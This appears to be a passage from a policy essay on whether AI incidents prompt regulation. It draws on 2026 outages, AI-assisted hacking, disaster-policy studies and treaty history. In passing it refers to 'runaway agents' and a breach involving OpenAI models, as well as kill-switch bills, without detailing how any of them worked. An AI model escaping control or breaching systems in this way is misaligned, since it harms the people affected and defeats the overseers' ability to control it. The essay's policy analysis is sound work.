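AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures. In October AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly afterwards. Raj Rajarajan of City St George's, University of London, was concerned that much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of AI. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) raised the possibility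 that layoffs had left companies less able to cope. These explanations call for different remedies, from more careful patching to more staff.

Clayton and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, answered questions at a House hearing on 18 November. The committee had planned the hearing, on threats to the country, long before the outages, but the outages dominated it (Giaritelli and Deese (2026), in *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington*). Clayton described the failures as "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and Mullin called the safe landing of more than 4,000 planes "a great success" (Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

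Senators Josh Hawley and Jack Reed, from opposite parties, wanted a fuller explanation. Mark Warner, the Democrat whose AI safety bill had failed that autumn, called the disruptions a "wake-up call" about AI but thought they were probably an unintended result of making systems safer. Neither view led quickly to new rules. On 19 November, Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, found little movement towards putting AI standards into federal law. The Stop Rogue AI Act, one of the bills she describes, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents, but it would not have prevented a faulty update at Microsoft or Apple.

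### Many attackers with many tools

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not think they were new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

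Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Many of these attacks probably involved AI, but victims usually see only the intrusion and cannot tell how much of the work a model did. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

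Defenders were also finding more flaws than ever. The security firm VulnCheck told Clubic that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, about the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security.

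The official advice was mostly to install patches quickly. After the startup Calif used AI to help find a serious flaw in the programming language Java, Oracle issued a fix, and the American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install it. But a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to study patches and work out how to attack systems that still lacked them. Taking time to test a patch therefore increases the risk of a break-in, but installing it in a hurry risks an outage like the NSA's.

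Repairs are also lagging. Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to a VulnCheck count cited by Infosecurity Magazine. Justin Cappos of New York University told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. If he is right, buying more AI to search for flaws will not help much unless organisations also pay people to repair and test their software.

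So far, diffuse harm has led mainly to warnings and patching. It is less clear how much more organisations have spent on defence because of the autumn's attacks. But the attacks give them a reason to buy more AI, as the flaws that Claude Mythos found did in the spring.

### A missing culprit or a missing regulator

The flash crash shows that regulators can impose binding rules without agreeing on a cause. Cyberattacks also have remedies that don't depend on the cause, since a patched system is harder for a criminal, a spy or a runaway agent to break into. But the SEC could give orders to every American stock exchange, while no American agency can make all companies and public bodies secure their computers or test their updates.

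The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 supports this explanation. The Transportation Security Administration already had authority over pipeline security but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. The FBI had quickly identified the criminal group responsible, so the case separates the effects of authority and attribution less clearly than the flash crash does. But the order applied to the pipeline companies, so it would have made as much sense if nobody had identified the attackers.

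Authority explains only part of the difference, since American bank regulators can already examine JPMorgan's systems and order changes, and the FAA runs its own network. The November failures were also brief and did little lasting damage, so officials may have seen no need for new rules. Pausing trading in a share for five minutes costs very little, whereas a hospital or small town may not be able to afford better security. By early December, only about three weeks had passed since the outages, and in 2010 the SEC took five weeks to approve its first rule, even with an unusually simple remedy.

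Attribution matters more for rules about AI itself. Legislators can require hospitals to install patches or banks to keep backups without knowing which model an attacker used. Holding an AI developer responsible for an attack requires evidence that its model was used, and the developer has no record to check when attackers run downloadable models on their own computers.

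## What studies of many crises find, and whether to count on a crisis

American regulators approved new trading rules five weeks after the flash crash. Most crises lead to less change, and people soon forget the ones that lead to none. A few researchers have also counted the forgotten crises, which gives a better idea of how often a crisis leads to change. They have mostly studied natural disasters and disease, but their results are relevant to a dispute in AI policy about whether a crisis will bring the rules that ordinary politics has not.

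### Four kinds of disaster

In his 1997 book, Birkland compared how the press and Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. What Congress discussed after an event depended heavily on who was already working on the problem. Scientists and engineers had long campaigned for earthquake research and stronger buildings, so after an earthquake Congress heard a lot about prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable advocates, and Congress mostly talked about relief for victims. Environmental groups were ready to use an oil spill against oil companies. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were so well organised that each side used Three Mile Island to repeat its case.

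Four fields in one country are not much to generalise from. But if the pattern holds, AI in 2026 looked more like nuclear power than earthquakes, because companies, safety campaigners and politicians who worried about China were all organised, and people drew conflicting lessons from the Hugging Face breach.

*During Disaster*, a later paper by DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues (2021), notes that many disasters produce no strong push for change. It cites research suggesting that one event is rarely enough, and that governments tend to act after several events have exposed the same problem. The runaway agents of 2026 could have that effect if people see them as one problem rather than a series of unrelated laboratory mistakes.

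### Disasters in 85 countries

The broadest test covers natural disasters worldwide. Under a 2005 United Nations plan, governments scored their own progress in reducing disaster risk, from 1 to 5, on 22 tasks. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015 to see whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period improved more by the second. They measured severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses, and judged what was unusual against each country's own history, going back as far as 1970.

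The countries with worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for national income, the type of disaster and each country's starting score. About three-quarters of the governments reported some progress, but disasters don't explain which ones did.

Responses varied widely between two rich countries, Chile and Japan. Both had economic losses several times their long-term averages, and Japan's included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile then reported an improvement of 0.85 points, one of the largest in the study, while Japan reported none.

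The study's measure is also blunt. Japan created an independent nuclear regulator after Fukushima, but this did not raise its average score for general disaster policy. Governments also graded themselves, and the disaster database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected a hundred, so many of its entries are ordinary floods and storms. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt that a series of familiar AI incidents will bring new rules by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a new kind of disaster or one that people can blame on a company.

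### Which rules follow a crisis

The book *Policy Shock* covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its editors wanted to know how rules change after a crisis, so they chose cases in which new regulation usually followed. The book therefore can't show how often a crisis leads to regulation. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this and note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps changed little regulation, while Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without any crisis.

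*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), an earlier work by one of the editors, lists the main ways a government may respond to a crisis: replacing officials, demanding more information, handing oversight to private bodies such as insurers, tightening standards, raising penalties, reorganising agencies, offering economic incentives or paying for research on new technology. Only some of these create a safety institution, and research money can speed a technology up. A study that counted every policy change after a crisis would therefore overstate how much crises improve safety.

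Wiener also suggested that governments prepare to learn from crises, for example by keeping a permanent body to investigate them. American aviation has one, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes whether or not the public is paying attention. AI had no close equivalent in July 2026. The main accounts of the Hugging Face breach came from the two companies involved, and OpenAI chose the outside groups that assessed its models' behaviour.

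### COVID-19 and tired audiences

The COVID-19 pandemic got more attention than almost any other event of recent decades. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the New York Times and in the Congressional Record, which prints what members of Congress say, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They compared these with case numbers for outbreaks of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu. By their reading, an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with almost 70% more entries in the Congressional Record, though their statistical model would normally imply closer to a doubling. Attention clearly surged on either reading, but the study covers only the first nine months of the pandemic.

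Despite that attention, none of the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020 was meant to prevent another pandemic. They paid for economic relief, testing and treatment, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. The largest provided $2 trillion. Prevention was missing partly because the emergency was still going on and Congress itself was struggling to meet. In December 2022, well after the study ended, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

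A long AI emergency could take up politicians' time in the same way. Officials facing the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 mostly told organisations to install patches, which was sensible but left little time for anything else. DeLeo and colleagues also concluded that COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it built up over weeks, struck everywhere and officials knew about it before the public did. A gradual rise in AI-assisted crime would not fit the definition either.

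People may also be getting harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after it, and finds that public attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic. The paper's explanation is that floods of information, misinformation and political division have weakened the effect of such events.

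Each group had only six hurricanes, so a few famous storms could make a large difference, and a fall in searches after 2020 does not prove that the pandemic caused it. People can also search for a hurricane without demanding a law. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the next AI incident will get at least as much attention as the last.

### Experiments with legislators and voters

Researchers can test what gets a politician's attention, even though they can't stage a disaster. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2021. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error,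 or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar.

The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories increased engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information increased it by 28%. The two were about equally effective. Messages about economic competition also worked about as well as messages about ethics. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

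These results suggest that advocates can interest legislators in AI's harms without a disaster, and that a story about one victim is not much more effective than a fact sheet. They also suggest that a story about China works just as well, which would help people who want to speed AI up. But clicking on a link is much easier than voting for a bill, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and a study of debates in three of those states, describes AI policy as more partisan now than in its early years. The same emails might therefore get a different response today.

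Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment on how people react to a real AI incident. The nearest thing is a commercial message test, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Its first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to try to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach, and the paper reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

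This is plausible, since a real break-in is harder to dismiss than a prediction by someone who sells the product. But the two rounds took place weeks apart. In that time people could follow the breach in the news, and the firm rewrote its messages, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the story itself.

Persuading voters may not be the main difficulty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate possible ways of regulating AI. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the scale, and political ideology made no clear difference to support. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, so an alarming incident might raise support further. But if most people already favour rules, the obstacles are probably the priorities of party leaders, the influence of companies and the rivalry between governments.

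One study, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), looks at AI incidents directly. It compares the risk level in reported self-driving car incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. The American government's policies of 2016 and 2017 had no statistically significant effect in either direction. The proposed explanation is that companies react so fast that the shock and the response cancel out in the figures. For instance, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company suspended its tests within nine days. Reported incidents of deepfakes, which anonymous users produce, did change significantly after new image generators came out.

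The paper concludes that incident trends depend on whether identifiable companies control how people use a system. That fits what happened after Three Mile Island, where it was clear which companies ran reactors. But a result that isn't significant could also mean the sample was too small, and reported incidents can rise just because journalists are paying more attention.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

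Statistical studies of disasters mostly concern national policy. There are too few cases involving treaties for statistical analysis, so people compare them individually. An essay on warning shots in The Option Space compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and concludes that five conditions make a warning shot more likely to produce an international agreement. The ozone hole met most of these conditions, but COVID-19 did not.

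| Condition | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| A body that can convene countries and draft a treaty | The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for talks | The World Health Organization (WHO) existed but could not enforce its rules |
| A clear cause | Scientists had suspected certain industrial gases since 1974 | Scientists identified the virus quickly but still dispute its origin |
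| Harm across borders | Thinner ozone threatened people's health in many countries | Millions of people died around the world |
| Political incentives to cooperate | The US government and the chemical company DuPont came to support limits | Rich countries secured vaccines for themselves, and the United States and China blamed each other |
| A solution ready to use | Substitutes for the gases were coming | Vaccines arrived within a year, but no treaty was ready |

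The chemical industry held off strict international limits on ozone-depleting gases for about ten years after the first scientific warning. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to push for a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, worked out compromises between governments. The treaty started with modest cuts that members could tighten later, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out 98% of these gases compared with 1990 levels.

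Even this case did not fully meet the second condition. When governments signed the protocol, scientists were still flying research aircraft over Antarctica to find out whether the gases had caused the hole. Negotiators acted on the older, more general theory that the gases destroy ozone. As with the flash crash, governments needed only an explanation good enough for the remedy to make sense.

The COVID-19 pandemic also had earlier warning shots. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to strengthen the International Health Regulations two years later. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 produced calls for better coordination but no new binding treaty. After COVID-19, governments spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025. It is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but nobody can enforce it, the United States is not taking part, and negotiators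 left the details of sharing pathogens for later. Scientists, by contrast, cooperated well, sharing genetic data and developing vaccines unusually fast, which they could do without settling who was to blame.

The five conditions are a sensible checklist, but four main cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. The essay calls the list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". The fourth condition is especially hard to apply, because it is hard to tell whether governments have enough reason to cooperate until they do. Clear attribution can also make agreement harder if the blame falls on a rival that people want to punish.

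The essay predicted that AI governance might grow through narrow responses to particular incidents instead of one large treaty, and so far that looks about right. The cause of the July breach was known within days, but the breach harmed an American company and exposed no obvious gap between countries. The United States and China then announced a very narrow response, a channel for discussing AI incidents.

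### The case for preparing

Wilkinson and colleagues draw on the same history to propose a plan for governments to follow before an AI crisis. In their March 2026 Chatham House paper, they call this approach "explicitly second-best".

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly propose drafting agreements in advance. Negotiators would settle the purpose, main obligations and technical language, and divide the text into modules so that governments could use the parts that fit the crisis. The paper's model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. American officials had a draft years before other governments were ready to agree. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to decide beforehand which events would trigger emergency powers, give AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis,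 and practise with simulated emergencies. They want companies to build ways to shut their systems down.

They conclude from their three case studies that harm needs to hit all the major powers about equally, a stricter condition than the Option Space essay's requirement that it cross borders. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in many rich countries at once, and governments responded with tougher capital rules and a new Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan.

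The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports the advice about triggers, because a threshold agreed in calmer conditions would have made the decision easier to predict and challenge.

It is less certain that prepared proposals make reform much more likely. All 85 countries in the disaster study had the same United Nations list of measures, and worse disasters did not make them carry it out faster. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a written amendment to the nuclear safety treaty, but other governments rejected it. Preparation probably helps when governments want to act and need a text, but it can't make them want to act.

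### Arguments against waiting

Some campaigners have gone beyond preparing for a disaster and hoped for one. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, who wanted a warning shot that year: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

The obvious objection to hoping for a small disaster is that it would hurt people. Sherman could answer that it is better than the much larger one it might prevent. But that argument works only if the small disaster is likely to bring effective rules, and the evidence from natural hazards gives little reason to think it would. People who say they hope for a disaster could also find it hard to win the public's trust after one. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this problem, since someone can plan for an emergency without wanting it to happen.

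Another objection is that people will misread the event. The Option Space essay itself argues that even dramatic harm may not work as a warning unless the public already knows how to interpret it. If a model helped criminals shut down a power grid, people might blame the criminals, the electricity company or a foreign government. Wilkinson and colleagues would answer this with joint investigations by allied governments and an agreed account of the cause. That might work among allies, but China would have little reason to accept an American finding that a Chinese model was responsible. Still, the message test after the Hugging Face breach suggests that people won't always misread such events, because a concrete event seems to have reached conservatives whom expert warnings did not.

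A shock may also bring more investment, as Sputnik and ChatGPT did. Wilkinson and colleagues decline to say what good governance would look like. They acknowledge that some people want governance to speed AI up, and their tools could serve that purpose too. For example, a government with an emergency power to control models could use it to make them safer or to acquire them for its own armed forces. Supporters of preparation can reply that companies and security agencies will have plans ready anyway, so safety advocates without plans will lose. That is a good reason to prepare, but not a reason to expect a crisis to favour safety.

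Leaders can also act without a crisis. The 85-country study found that most governments reported progress whether or not they had suffered unusual disasters. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without an AI disaster to prompt it. Even Cold War rivals agreed on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 before anything had gone badly wrong in either place, although both treaties mostly restricted activities that governments had not yet begun. The Option Space essay doubts that acting early on AI will be as easy, because companies compete fiercely, governments increasingly treat AI as a security issue, and politics has become more divided.

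Wilkinson and colleagues are probably right that a binding agreement between the United States and China was out of reach in early 2026. Their argument is much weaker for national rules, since California and New York both passed laws on frontier models before the runaway agents became news. The difference matters because a drafted treaty gives no protection until it takes effect. If the first severe AI crisis is also the worst, only rules already in force will help.

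### After the July breach

The breach gave people with prepared plans a chance to use them. Representative Ted Lieu could introduce his kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI's admission because he already had a draft. But the bill's exemption for testing meant it might not cover the breach. Proposals written in advance will often have this weakness, because the people drafting them cannot know what will happen. Drafting them in modules, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, would help only if somebody checked the modules against the event before a vote.

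Senator Mark Warner, who had his own AI safety bill, evidently did not think the breach had frightened Congress enough. Engagious called the timing of the breach serendipitous for its message testing.

By the Chatham House criteria, the July breach was unlikely to produce a global agreement, because it did little damage and did not threaten the major powers equally. Someone who believes that a warning shot will change policy can therefore say that the real one has not happened yet. That may be true, but people could say the same after every incident that fails to change policy, so the belief is very hard to prove wrong.
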